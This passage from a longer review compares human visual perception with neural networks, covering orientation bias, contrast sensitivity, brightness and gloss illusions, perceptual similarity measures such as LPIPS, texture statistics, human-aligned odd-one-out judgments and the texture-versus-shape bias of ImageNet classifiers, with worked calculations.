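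In a VGG-16 trained on ordinary photographs, the information peaked near horizontal and vertical from the middle layers onward. It was nearly flat in networks with random weights, although their deepest layer showed a weak preference for horizontal and vertical, less than a fifth as strong as the trained network's. This weak preference may arise because the pixels and filters form square grids.

Henderson and Serences then trained twelve new networks, four each on ImageNet photographs that were upright, rotated by 22.5 degrees, or rotated by 45 degrees. They showed every photograph through a soft circular window, so that its straight borders couldn't influence the result, and left out the usual random left-right flips. The peaks moved with the photographs, by 22.5 and 45 degrees, so the bias must come mainly from the training images.

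Rotating the images doesn't show what in them is responsible, because it also rotates anything the camera added, including the edges of JPEG's square blocks and the effect of photographers holding their cameras level. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf's calibrated photographs have the same two peaks, so the regularity isn't peculiar to compressed pictures from the web.

The network's bias also differs in shape from the human one. The network's information about orientation was highest about five degrees to either side of horizontal and vertical and dipped exactly on them, whereas human performance generally has a single peak. The dip arises because many units are narrowly tuned to exactly vertical or horizontal. A tuning curve's slope is zero at its peak, so these units carry no information about small changes around their preferred orientation. Henderson and Serences suggest that the network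 may be better suited to detecting common orientations than to measuring them. They also note that experiments on people usually test more widely spaced angles and might have missed a dip.

"Human orientation bias" can also mean the direction of people's errors, which is less consistent than the difference in precision. *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system* discusses reports that people's judgments shift towards horizontal and vertical in some experiments and away from them in others, possibly depending on whether the noise is in the image or in the brain. Henderson and Serences's result concerns only precision.

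It is not obvious why training a network to name objects should make it more precise about common orientations. In 2022 Benjamin and colleagues offered an explanation that requires no pressure towards efficiency. Ordinary training learns common features first. In the simplest linear network, the error in the weight for a feature shrinks over time t as

e(t) = e(0) · exp(−ηλt),

where η is the learning rate and λ is the feature's variance in the training data. If one feature has twice the variance of another, then by the time the error for the rarer feature has halved, the error for the common one has fallen to a quarter. Henderson and Serences's results fit this account. The bias was already pronounced after 50,000 of the 400,000 training steps, and by their overall measure it declined after step 100,000.

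Experience can therefore produce an oblique effect in a network, but animals may acquire theirs differently. Henderson and Serences cite work showing that cats raised in darkness can have an even larger surplus of cells tuned to horizontal and vertical. Evolution might have built the statistics of natural scenes into the visual system before birth. Learning clearly matters for some tasks. In *Mice use robust and common strategies to discriminate natural scenes*, researchers trained four mice on images rotated by 90 degrees, and the orientations that best predicted their choices also shifted by about 90 degrees. But the experiment measured which information the mice used to tell particular images apart, not how finely they could see.

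### Contrast sensitivity in networks that clean up images

JPEG's quantization tables roughly encode the human contrast sensitivity curves. Sensitivity to brightness contrast peaks at intermediate spatial frequencies, while sensitivity to colour contrast falls steadily from coarse stripes to fine ones. In *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders*, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for these curves in networks that had received no information about them.

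Researchers trained small convolutional networks to restore degraded images. The most successful networks were trained on images with blur and noise like those the eye adds. The researchers then gave the networks gratings and measured how much of each grating's contrast reached the output. The best network reproduced the human sensitivity curves for brightness, colour and flicker with a typical error of 11% of the maximum sensitivity.

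A short calculation shows why removing blur and noise should favour middling frequencies. Let S(f) be the power of the clean images at frequency f, B(f) the fraction of contrast that survives the blur, and N the power of the noise. The linear filter that restores the image with the smallest average squared error multiplies each grating by

W(f) = B(f)S(f) / [B(f)²S(f) + N].

Suppose that S/N = 1000/f², so power falls with frequency as it does in photographs, and that B = exp(−f/10). The filter's gain is then:

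| Frequency | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1.10 | 1.44 | 1.69 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

The filter boosts middle frequencies to undo the blur but suppresses the highest ones, where little remains except noise. Without blur or noise, its gain is 1 at every frequency. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues also found that networks trained only to reproduce their input did not develop human-like curves.

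The calculation uses only one fact about photographs, their falling power spectrum. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on cartoons developed similar curves. Sharp edges alone can produce that spectrum, so cartoons probably share it. The result is therefore weak evidence about natural scenes in particular.

A more serious difficulty is that deeper networks removed blur and noise better but matched human contrast sensitivity less well. If that sensitivity were simply the best solution to removing blur and noise, the deeper networks should have matched it more closely. Li and colleagues take this as a warning about using such networks to explain vision. The shallow networks may resemble people because of their limitations, some of which people may share. The researchers also fitted two scale factors to the human curves before comparing them, which makes the reported error smaller.

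The curve also depends on how one measures it. In 2023, Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner added a simple classifier to each of 240 trained networks without changing the networks' weights. They trained the classifier to pick which of two natural images had more contrast, then used gratings to test what the network and classifier could detect together. Human-like curves appeared in networks trained for many purposes, including naming objects. Networks trained to denoise or reproduce images matched people best, although training on reproduction had not produced a human-like curve in Li and colleagues' study. The results may differ because Li and colleagues measured the contrast of the output image, while Akbarinia and colleagues measured what a classifier could extract from inside the network.

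Multimodal language models can be tested more like people because they answer questions about images in words. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity Function of Multimodal Vision-Language Models*, asked several models whether they could see faint patterns. Some came close to the shape or the height of the human contrast sensitivity curve, but none matched both, and the wording of the question changed the answers considerably. The group extended the method in *Contrast sensitivity in multimodal large language models* (2026).

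### Illusions of brightness and colour

A grey patch on a dark background looks lighter than the same grey on a light background. Between 2019 and 2020, Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested illusions like this one on networks they had trained on natural images to remove noise, remove blur or correct for coloured light. They compared each network's output at two places where the input pixels were identical. The outputs often differed in the direction that people report.

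Much of this follows from a simple kind of filter. Gomez-Villa and colleagues analysed linear approximations of networks trained to remove noise or blur, and found filters with a centre and an opposing surround. Suppose a filter subtracts 30% of the average brightness around a pixel from the pixel itself. A patch with brightness 0.5 gives 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44 on a background of 0.2, but 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.26 on a background of 0.8. A network that reproduces the illusion hasn't necessarily learned anything more complicated than this filter, which anyone could write by hand. Training still matters, because a filter with random weights would be as likely to shift the patch's brightness in the opposite direction to the one people see.

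In White's illusion, grey bars replace parts of the black stripes in a black-and-white grating, and identical grey bars replace parts of the white stripes. The bars on the black stripes look lighter, even when more of their border touches white than black. This makes the illusion a harder test, because a filter that subtracts the average of its surroundings can easily predict the reverse. In 2007 Corney and Lotto trained networks to estimate how much light surfaces reflect in artificial scenes with uneven lighting. All the networks developed the ordinary contrast illusion, but White's illusion appeared only in those trained on three-dimensional scenes rather than flat ones. This comparison is a useful control because it ties the illusion to a specific property of the training scenes, though the scenes were very simple.

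Networks also have illusions that people don't. Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that some of their networks shifted brightness or colour in ways inconsistent with human perception, and that deeper, more flexible networks could match people less well. Li and colleagues found something similar for contrast sensitivity, which is unsurprising because the two studies share researchers and examine similar networks.

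In 2025, Gomez-Villa and colleagues found human-like shifts in brightness and colour inside diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They used the models to create new illusions in realistic pictures, and people who viewed the pictures experienced the illusions too. Predicting a new human error is better evidence than reproducing a famous one, because nobody could have chosen the network for its success on an illusion that didn't exist yet. The new illusions were still of a known type, so the study mainly extended existing findings about brightness and colour.

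### Gloss

Brightness illusions may need only simple filters, but judging gloss is harder because an observer must separate a surface's material from its shape and lighting. A glossy surface produces highlights by reflecting some light as a mirror does. The size and sharpness of these highlights also depend on the surface's curvature and lighting, so people make mistakes. In 2012 Marlow, Kim and Anderson showed that surfaces with the same reflectance can look more or less glossy when their bumpiness or lighting changes. The contrast, sharpness and extent of the visible highlights predicted these errors well.

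Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, asked whether a network that had not learned from people would make the same errors they do. They rendered 10,000 images of bumpy surfaces that varied in gloss, shape and lighting. An unsupervised network learned to compress each image into ten numbers and to predict its pixels one by one from those numbers and the preceding pixels. Although the network received no labels, its ten numbers grouped the images by gloss and by lighting.

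The researchers then needed a way to read gloss from the ten numbers z₁ to z₁₀. They used a weighted sum,

gloss = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀ + b,

and chose the weights from the known reflectance of the rendered surfaces. The network was therefore unsupervised, but the final step used correct answers from the rendering program. Neither step used human judgments. For comparison, Storrs and colleagues trained supervised networks to distinguish glossy surfaces from matte ones directly.

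The unsupervised network predicted people's gloss ratings of new images better than the supervised networks or the true reflectance did. It also predicted, image by image, when shape or lighting made a surface look glossier or duller than it was.

If the network had recovered reflectance perfectly, its values would equal the true ones and could predict people's judgments no better than the true values do. Because it predicts them better, its errors must tend in the same direction as people's. This is probably because both rely on image cues that usually accompany gloss, such as strong, sharp highlights, and go wrong when bumps or lighting change those cues without changing the material.

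Some of the cues people use to judge gloss must be more complex than the distribution of brightness. In 2007 Motoyoshi and colleagues proposed that people judge gloss partly from skewness, which is high when an image is mostly dark with a few very bright spots. Anderson and Kim replied in 2009 that moving or rotating the highlights leaves the skewness almost unchanged but destroys the impression of gloss, because highlights have to fit the shading around them. So human gloss perception depends on some of the geometry of reflection, though it doesn't recover reflectance exactly. An observer could learn from images alone how highlights and shading fit together.

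Supervised training can also produce human-like errors. In 2021, Prokott, Tamura and Fleming trained thousands of supervised networks on more than 70,000 rendered scenes and searched for those that agreed best with people. Using 60 images that people consistently misjudged, they found networks that made many of the same mistakes. But choosing the most human-like of several thousand networks is a form of fitting to human data, which Storrs and colleagues avoided when they trained their network.

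The training images also limit Storrs and colleagues' conclusion, because they all showed computer-rendered surfaces of one general kind. The researchers chose the range of gloss, bumpiness and lighting, and an unsupervised network organises its code around whatever varies. A good control would be to change these ranges, retrain the network and see whether its illusions change. Photographs of real objects with measured reflectances would then show whether the same cues matter outside the renderings.

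### Faces and lighting in generative models

Most of these studies tested small networks or simple pictures. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested whether 25 large image and video generation models match human judgments of which altered pictures are unnatural.

These models learn by trying to undo random noise that engineers add to an image, or by solving a closely related prediction problem. A large prediction error suggests that an image is unlike the training images, but it also depends on how complicated the image is. Fukiage therefore compared each picture with an altered version of itself:

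u = L(altered) − L(original),

where L is the model's prediction error averaged over many noise levels and 20 random draws of noise. A positive u means that the alteration made the image harder for the model to predict. People rated the same pictures for naturalness, and none of their ratings entered the calculation of u.

The first test used the Thatcher illusion. Turning the eyes and mouth upside down makes an upright face look grotesque, but the change is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. Measured in standard deviations, the effect for people fell from 2.73 in upright faces to 1.09 in inverted ones. For the five models closest to human ratings, the median effect fell from 2.44 to 0.91.

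Across all 280 pairs of face images, the median correlation between a model's scores and the human ratings was 0.75, and the best model reached 0.84. Part of this correlation comes from the average difference between upright and inverted faces. After Fukiage removed that difference, the median correlation fell to 0.41, so the models also captured some of the variation among faces.

Photographs rarely show faces upside down, which probably explains why the models were less sensitive to changes in inverted faces. People also see few inverted faces, so the result fits the idea that experience shapes this sensitivity in both people and models. Fukiage used existing models and didn't retrain any on inverted faces, which would have tested the explanation directly. The largest model in a family trained only on ImageNet still reached a correlation of 0.58, so the effect doesn't require a specialized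 face dataset.

The second test used 288 pairs of rendered scenes with incorrect shadows, reflections or light directions, which people often overlook. People noticed a wrongly turned shadow when the object was a teapot, whose spout and handle show which way the shadow should point, but tolerated it for shapes without such landmarks. The models that matched people most closely showed the same difference, even though they would have been more accurate if they had penalised every physical error.

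The models agreed with people much less on lighting than on faces, with a median correlation of 0.33 and a maximum of 0.64. The clearest failure was on colour, where people strongly objected to a slightly wrong hue in an object's reflection but the change had little effect on the models. Larger models were more sensitive to altered reflections, although they agreed with people no better. Deleting a shadow made the scene physically wrong but could lower a model's prediction error, presumably because an image with less in it is easier to predict.

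The models' judgments also matched people's best at an earlier, noisier stage of noise removal than the stage at which the models were most sensitive to the alterations. This was true of all 25 models on the lighting test and 20 of 25 on the faces. As noise is removed, a model can therefore become better at detecting a change while its judgments become less like people's.

Fukiage acknowledges that using existing models makes the cause of their resemblance to people uncertain. The models differ in size, architecture and training, and their training images may reflect human preferences because people selected them. Some models that matched people well had no explicit training on human preferences, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

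### Could the curves match for other reasons?

A network's results can resemble human results for reasons that have little to do with vision. This objection applies most strongly to contrast sensitivity. No image can hold stripes finer than one light-dark cycle every two pixels, so any network's sensitivity must fall to zero by that point, and pooling can reduce it sooner. If sensitivity is also low for very coarse stripes, the sensitivity curve has a hump. A researcher can move the hump sideways by choosing how many pixels correspond to one degree of visual angle, and up or down by rescaling sensitivity. With both adjustments, many humps will resemble the human one.

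One answer is to fix the viewing distance in advance and repeat the measurement at several image resolutions. If the peak stays at the same number of cycles per pixel, the pixel grid is probably responsible. If it stays at the same number of cycles per degree, with the simulated blur and noise of the eye unchanged, the task is a better explanation. Testing an untrained network with the same layers shows how much of the curve comes from pooling and filter size.

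These checks can rule out explanations based on the network's design, but they don't identify which property of the training images matters. Identifying it requires changing the training images and testing a prediction that could fail. Henderson and Serences's experiment is a good example, because they rotated the training images and could predict in advance how far the peaks should move. A matching curve from a network trained in only one way hasn't been tested like this.

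Changing a network's training images can also help explain a human error that looks irrational. People tend to feel more confident when a picture has both more contrast and more noise, even if they are no more accurate. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* reproduced this bias in networks trained on images that varied in both contrast and noise. The bias disappeared when the training images had a fixed ratio of contrast to noise, and it reversed when they had fixed contrast and only the noise varied. Relying on contrast is sensible for the first set of images, where high contrast usually goes with accurate judgments, and becomes a mistake only in an experiment that separates contrast from accuracy.

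## Network features as a measure of how alike two images look

Engineers who compress, sharpen or generate images need a number for how different two pictures look to a person. The simplest candidate is the average squared difference between their pixels, but it often gives the wrong answer. For example, shifting a row of fine stripes with brightness 0, 1, 0, 1 by one pixel gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The two rows look almost the same, yet the squared difference is 1 at every pixel. Replacing the original stripes with plain grey, 0.5 everywhere, gives a squared difference of only 0.25, so by this measure the grey is more like the stripes than the shifted copy is.

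Engineers found that they could produce better-looking pictures by comparing images using the responses each image causes in a network trained to name objects. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) tested how well such comparisons match human judgments of similarity.

### How LPIPS compares two images

Their measure, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), passes both images through the same network. At each position in a layer, the responses of all the features form a list of numbers. LPIPS rescales each list to length 1, subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight for that feature, and adds up the squares:

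d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ Σ_c [wₗ(c) · (ŷₗ(c, p) − ŷ₀ₗ(c, p))]².

Here ŷₗ(c, p) is the rescaled response of feature c at position p in layer l to image x, ŷ₀ₗ(c, p) is the same for image x₀, Nₗ is the number of positions in the layer, and wₗ(c) is the weight.

Suppose a layer has one position and two features, which respond to the original image with 3 and 4. Dividing these responses by their vector length, 5, rescales them to 0.6 and 0.8. A distorted copy that produces 4 and 3 has rescaled responses of 0.8 and 0.6, so with both weights set to 1, its distance from the original is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Another copy that produces 6 and 8 has a distance of zero, although its raw responses differ much more from the original's. Rescaling therefore makes LPIPS sensitive to the relative strengths of the features at each position, but not to their overall strength.

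Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments. Online workers saw a 64-by-64-pixel image patch with two distorted copies and chose the copy that looked closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts and errors produced by real image-processing software. The researchers used small patches to limit the influence of the objects in the pictures.

People can judge similarity by their own criteria, so the researchers added a test with a correct answer. Workers saw two patches for a second each and said whether they were identical. Measures that better predicted people's similarity choices also tended to better predict which patches people would confuse, with a correlation of 0.928.

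A measure's score is the share of people whose choice it matches. If four out of five people choose the first copy, a measure that also chooses it scores 80%. A person who chooses the first copy with 80% probability scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% on average, so a good measure can outscore a typical person.

| Measure | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| HDR-VDP, a model calibrated on what people can see | 61.4% |
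| SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure | 63.1% |
| Squared pixel differences | 63.2% |
| FSIMc, which compares hand-designed features | 63.8% |
| Network with random weights | 64.3% |
| BiGAN, trained without labels | 68.4% |
| AlexNet, trained to name objects | 68.9% |
| AlexNet with weights w fitted to human judgments | 69.8% |
| People | 73.9% |

A network with random weights improves on pixel differences by 1.1 percentage points and trained AlexNet by 5.7, so about four-fifths of AlexNet's advantage comes from training. BiGAN's score shows that the training needs no labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that perceptual similarity may be a consequence of representing important structure in the world rather than a special function. Their comparisons support this only in part, because they varied the network's task but not the photographs, and so don't show which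 regularities of the images matter.

HDR-VDP did worse than plain pixel differences, although it is the closest of these measures to the perceptual model in an audio encoder. This is probably because it was designed to predict which errors are visible, rather than which of two clearly visible errors looks worse.

Fitting the weights to human judgments set about 80% of them to zero in AlexNet's first layer, against 28% in its last convolutional layer, so the edge filters contributed relatively little. On the outputs of real software, fitting these weights raised AlexNet's score from 65.0% to 65.3%, while retraining every layer on the judgments lowered it to 64.3%. Features learned from another task apparently transferred better to new distortions than features fitted closely to the distortions used in training.

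Measuring how alike two images look may not require a learned network. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023) compare images by solving a least-squares problem on their pixels, with no neural network and no prior training. If the correlations among an image's own pixels are enough for a good measure, the success of LPIPS is weaker evidence that people and networks share anything more elaborate.

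### Better classifiers are often worse measures

Zhang and colleagues also found that networks with better features for classification tended to match human judgments better, with a correlation of 0.64. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) trained 722 networks on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and scored them on the same human judgments. Agreement with people rose with accuracy only among fairly poor classifiers, and fell as accuracy increased further.

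ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, classified 52.0% of the photographs correctly and scored 68.5% on similarity. The more accurate EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3% correctly but scored 67.2% on similarity. The best ResNet on similarity had only six layers and scored 69.1%, while the 200-layer version scored 67.6%. Stopping the 200-layer network's training early raised its score to 69.5%. With a different way of comparing features, an early-stopped six-layer network reached 70.2%, matching the best network that Zhang and colleagues had trained directly on human judgments. But Kumar and colleagues found this six-layer network by comparing hundreds of networks on the test, so its score is probably slightly too high.

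Kumar and colleagues leave the cause of this pattern open. One obvious explanation is that a good classifier learns to ignore changes that people can see but that don't affect the label, such as a little blur. They tested this by comparing the distances a network assigned to the closer and the more distant copy. In the 200-layer network, the gap between these distances stayed fairly constant during training while agreement with people fell. Reducing the number of ImageNet classes narrowed the difference between the six-layer and 200-layer networks but didn't remove it. Reliance on fine detail didn't explain the pattern either, since the six-layer network relied on it more.

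The differences are small, and every standard trained network still beat random weights. But the best classifiers did not match human judgments of similarity best, as they should have if those judgments followed directly from being good at naming objects. The match may depend on the most common regularities of photographs, which networks learn first in ordinary training. Later training would then add distinctions that help with labels but matter less to how a patch looks. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why stopping training early improves the match.

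### Reconstruction in a model built like early vision

Hernández-Cámara, Malo and Laparra (2025), in *From Images to Perception*, removed object naming and used PerceptNet, a network whose stages imitate the pathway from the retina to V1. One of its operations, divisive normalisation, divides each response by the activity around it, which is one way to model masking. If the divisor is 1 plus the surrounding activity, an error of 0.1 stays at 0.1 in a blank area but shrinks to 0.02 where the surrounding activity is 4.

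The researchers joined PerceptNet to a mirror-image network that turns its output back into pixels, and trained the pair to reconstruct about 200,000 ImageNet photographs. They then compared the distances between images at each layer with people's ratings of the images in TID2013, a standard collection of 3,000 distorted pictures made from 25 originals. Agreement peaked at PerceptNet's final stage, which is modelled on V1.

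Some peak in the middle of the network is likely even if nothing there resembles V1. The second half of the network has to recover the original pixels, so distances near its output should approach pixel differences, which are a poor measure of how alike two images look. The designers also built known facts about vision into the architecture. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues report no scores for the same architecture with random weights, so we can't tell from their results what the network learned from reconstruction and what it had at the start.

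Training did affect agreement with human ratings, because agreement changed with the task while the architecture stayed the same. Agreement improved when the network had to remove moderate noise or slight blur, and declined when the noise or blur was strong. Mildly encouraging sparse responses helped a little. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues suggest that the visual system may be tuned to remove these levels of distortion. The best levels might also depend on the distortions in TID2013, so it would be useful to check them against a second set of ratings.

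### Textures from feature correlations

LPIPS compares features position by position, which makes it unsuitable for textures. Two photographs of the same gravel look alike even though no stone in one lines up with a stone in the other. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept the features but discarded their positions. For each layer they calculated a table called a Gram matrix,

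Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ,

where Fᵢₖ is the response of feature i at position k. Suppose that a layer has four positions, and that features 1 and 2 both respond with 1 at the first and third positions and with 0 elsewhere. G₁₂ is then 2. It is still 2 if both features move to the second and fourth positions. If only one of them moves, it drops to 0. The matrix records which features occur together, but not where.

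The program synthesises a texture by adjusting pixels, as in feature visualisation, but here the goal is to match the image's Gram matrices to those of a photograph. The idea that local correlations determine how a texture looks goes back to Béla Julesz in the 1960s. In 2000 Portilla and Simoncelli built a successful texture model from edge-like filters and a carefully chosen set of statistics. Gatys and colleagues replaced the filters with the features of VGG-19, an object classifier, and used one kind of statistic throughout.

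If people can't tell the synthetic texture from the original, the two are metamers, physically different images that look the same. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2017), in *A parametric texture model based on deep convolutional features*, tested this with 12 natural textures. Observers saw three patches and had to find the one that differed. When the patches appeared briefly, slightly away from the centre of gaze, people couldn't distinguish the network's version from the original for 10 of the 12 textures. Portilla and Simoncelli's older model did slightly better, with 11. When people could look directly at each patch, they couldn't distinguish the network's version for nine textures, compared with only four for the older model.

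The learned features capture texture details that the older statistics miss, but these details matter mainly when people look directly at the texture. The network's features were also incomplete. Adding the power spectrum, one of the simplest image statistics, to the matched statistics improved two of the three remaining textures. A Gram matrix records which features occur together at the same position, so it can miss a pattern that repeats at regular intervals over a long distance.

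Good synthesis also doesn't prove that the network learned what matters from training on photographs. In 2016, Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues produced convincing textures from a shallow network with random filters. Matching many feature correlations can constrain an image tightly, whatever the features are.

The method works much less well for scenes. *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers* describes a model that matches VGG-19's texture features separately in many regions of a picture. People could tell the model's images from the originals more easily when the original looked like a scene than when it looked like a texture. Correlations between features summarise textures such as gravel well, but they don't specify how the parts of a scene fit together.

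In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) asked whether Gram matrices also group textures as people do. They took 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 categories, such as "striped", "woven" and "blotchy", and calculated Gram matrices from five layers of each of 12 classifiers. A clustering program then divided the photographs into 47 groups, using only the distances between their matrices.

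If the groups had matched the human categories exactly, the two would have shared log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits of information. The best layers reached about 2.7 bits, roughly as informative as narrowing 47 equally likely categories to seven. Deeper layers generally did better. Networks that scored higher on Brain-Score, a set of tests of how well networks predict brain activity and object recognition, did no better on textures. But with only 12 networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

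The 2.7 bits measure how well distances between matrices reproduce the categories. They are not a limit on what the matrices contain, since a classifier trained on the category names might extract more. Also, not everyone would sort the pictures into exactly these 47 groups, because a surface can be both striped and woven.

### Similarity of meaning

People also judge two things to be alike because of what they are. Cognitive scientists study this with the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one that doesn't belong. A network can do the same task if researchers measure how similar each pair of images is in its feature space. The image outside the most similar pair is the odd one out.

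In November 2025 Google DeepMind published a study of this task in *Nature*. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, by two of the researchers, Lampinen and Greff (2025), describes some of the results. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and networks pick the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most of the networks pick the cat, because they give more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture. The researchers found disagreements like this in many networks, including ones trained without labels.

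Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) compared people with networks on three kinds of triplet in the preprint of *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They counted how often each network chose the answer that most people gave. Guessing would match that answer 33% of the time.

| Images in the triplet | Networks before alignment | Networks after alignment | Agreement among people |
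|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| On either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before alignment, the networks captured category boundaries well but captured the relations between broad categories poorly. Ordinary classifier training does little to teach these relations. The penalty depends only on the probability the network gives the correct label, so mistaking a fox for a starfish is penalised no more than mistaking it for a wolf. A network trained on Ecoset, a set of photographs chosen to be closer to everyday experience, also matched people poorly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose models that accept text and images, did about as well as the better vision networks or slightly better. Newer models may have improved on this.

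The researchers then trained networks on human judgments. They first kept a large vision network's weights fixed and fitted a linear transformation of its features to human choices from THINGS, a dataset with millions of judgments about which of three images is the odd one out, but only a few thousand images. This "teacher" matched human choices on 61.7% of new triplets, close to the 66.7% limit set by disagreement among people. The researchers then used the teacher to label millions of triplets from ImageNet and trained other networks to reproduce those labels, including the teacher's uncertainty.

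Afterwards, images from the same category tended to lie closer together and images from unrelated categories further apart. In one network, images of lizards had been close to those of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but they moved towards other animals. The networks' uncertainty also became more human-like. For triplets from broadly different categories, the correlation between their uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5. Some networks chose the majority answer more often than people agreed with each other. Similarly, a good measure can outscore a typical person on Zhang and colleagues' test.

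### Information in the features and distances between them

The teacher's success shows that a network can contain information that its distances barely reflect. Suppose that two numbers describe each image. The first is 1 if the image shows a mammal and 0 if it doesn't, and the second represents the background colour. The fox is (1, 5), the starfish (0, 5) and the cat (1, 2). The squared distance is 1 between the fox and the starfish and 9 between the fox and the cat, so the cat is the odd one out because of its background colour. Multiplying the first number by 10 raises the squared distance between the fox and the starfish to 100 and leaves the fox and the cat at 9. The starfish is now the odd one out, although the multiplication added no information about which animals are mammals.

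A linear transformation can stretch, shrink and combine features, but it can't add information about an image that the features lack. Much of the information the teacher needed to match human judgments must therefore have been in the original features, and the human judgments supplied the weights for the transformation. The later networks are less clear evidence because retraining also changed their features.

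In the results on image quality, the six-layer network's lead over the 200-layer network shrank from 1.5 points to 0.8 when Kumar and colleagues fitted weights to human judgments. Part of the more accurate 200-layer network's disadvantage therefore came from how its distances weighted the features. A network may get a low similarity score even if it has learned what people see. Because the fit uses human judgments, its success doesn't show that the network learned from photographs alone to judge similarity as people do.

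Human judgments also helped the networks classify images. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tested them on learning categories from a single labelled example, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains suggest that human groupings help networks generalise. But the tests use categories that people defined, such as kinds of pets, birds and flowers, so they can't show whether the groupings would help with tasks that don't involve human categories.

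## Texture and shape in object classifiers

Disagreements like the one over the cat and the starfish fit the well-known claim that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, while people recognise them mainly by shape. The claim dates from 2018, and researchers still disagree about how much of it is true.

### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. They used style transfer, an extension of texture synthesis with Gram matrices, to combine 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 photographs of textures. Style transfer adjusts an image until its features match those of, for example, a cat photograph position by position, while its Gram matrices match those of elephant skin. The result has a cat's outline and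 an elephant's wrinkles. For manufactured objects, the "texture" was often many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles.

The set contained 1,280 pictures in 16 categories. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. Geirhos and colleagues then calculated

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

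where n_shape and n_texture count the answers that match the picture's shape and its texture. All other answers drop out.

People's shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. InceptionV1, which the study calls GoogLeNet, scored 31.2%, even though it contains units that detect windows above wheels.

The researchers then retrained ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. The outlines mostly survive, but the texture no longer predicts the label. The network's shape bias rose to 81%. This data control shows that a convolutional architecture does not force a network to prefer texture. The retrained network was also more accurate under almost every kind of distortion except blur, but it classified only 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.1%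 for the original.

One likely reason networks learn to rely on texture is that tiny patches of ordinary photographs contain a great deal of information about the label, much as Chapman's account of shallow patterns would suggest. Brendel and Bethge designed BagNets to process only small patches of an image, without the relations between distant parts. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet included the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50, which processes the whole image, and 0.5% for random guessing. Restyling the images removes most of the information in the patches. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested both designs on Stylized-ImageNet, the BagNet's accuracy fell to 10.0%, while ResNet-50's fell only to 79.0%.

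### How cropping and colour changes affect the bias

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that much of the texture bias depends on how engineers prepare the photographs. Engineers usually train a network on random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the photograph. A crop that small may show a dog's fur but not its outline. Training ResNet-50 on central crops instead raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

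Random colour changes, blur and noise raised the shape bias further. Combined with larger crops and longer training, they brought it to 62.2% without any restyled paintings. The score rose both because the network labelled more of the conflict pictures by shape (38.3%, up from 11.7%) and because it labelled fewer by texture (23.3%, down from 48.4%). Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

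Labels could also encourage a network to use texture, since many dog breeds have similar outlines but different coats. But removing the labels made less difference than changing the images. A self-supervised ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 40.4% for a supervised one trained with the same image alterations. Imitating the brain did not help either, as CORnet-S, whose design follows the primate visual pathway, scored 20.3%.

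Networks that classify images by texture still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze AlexNet's weights and trained a simple classifier on the responses of its last convolutional layer. It identified the shape in 77.9% of conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. With ResNet-50, texture was identified more often than shape, at 80.9% compared with 66.2%.

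### Local and global shape

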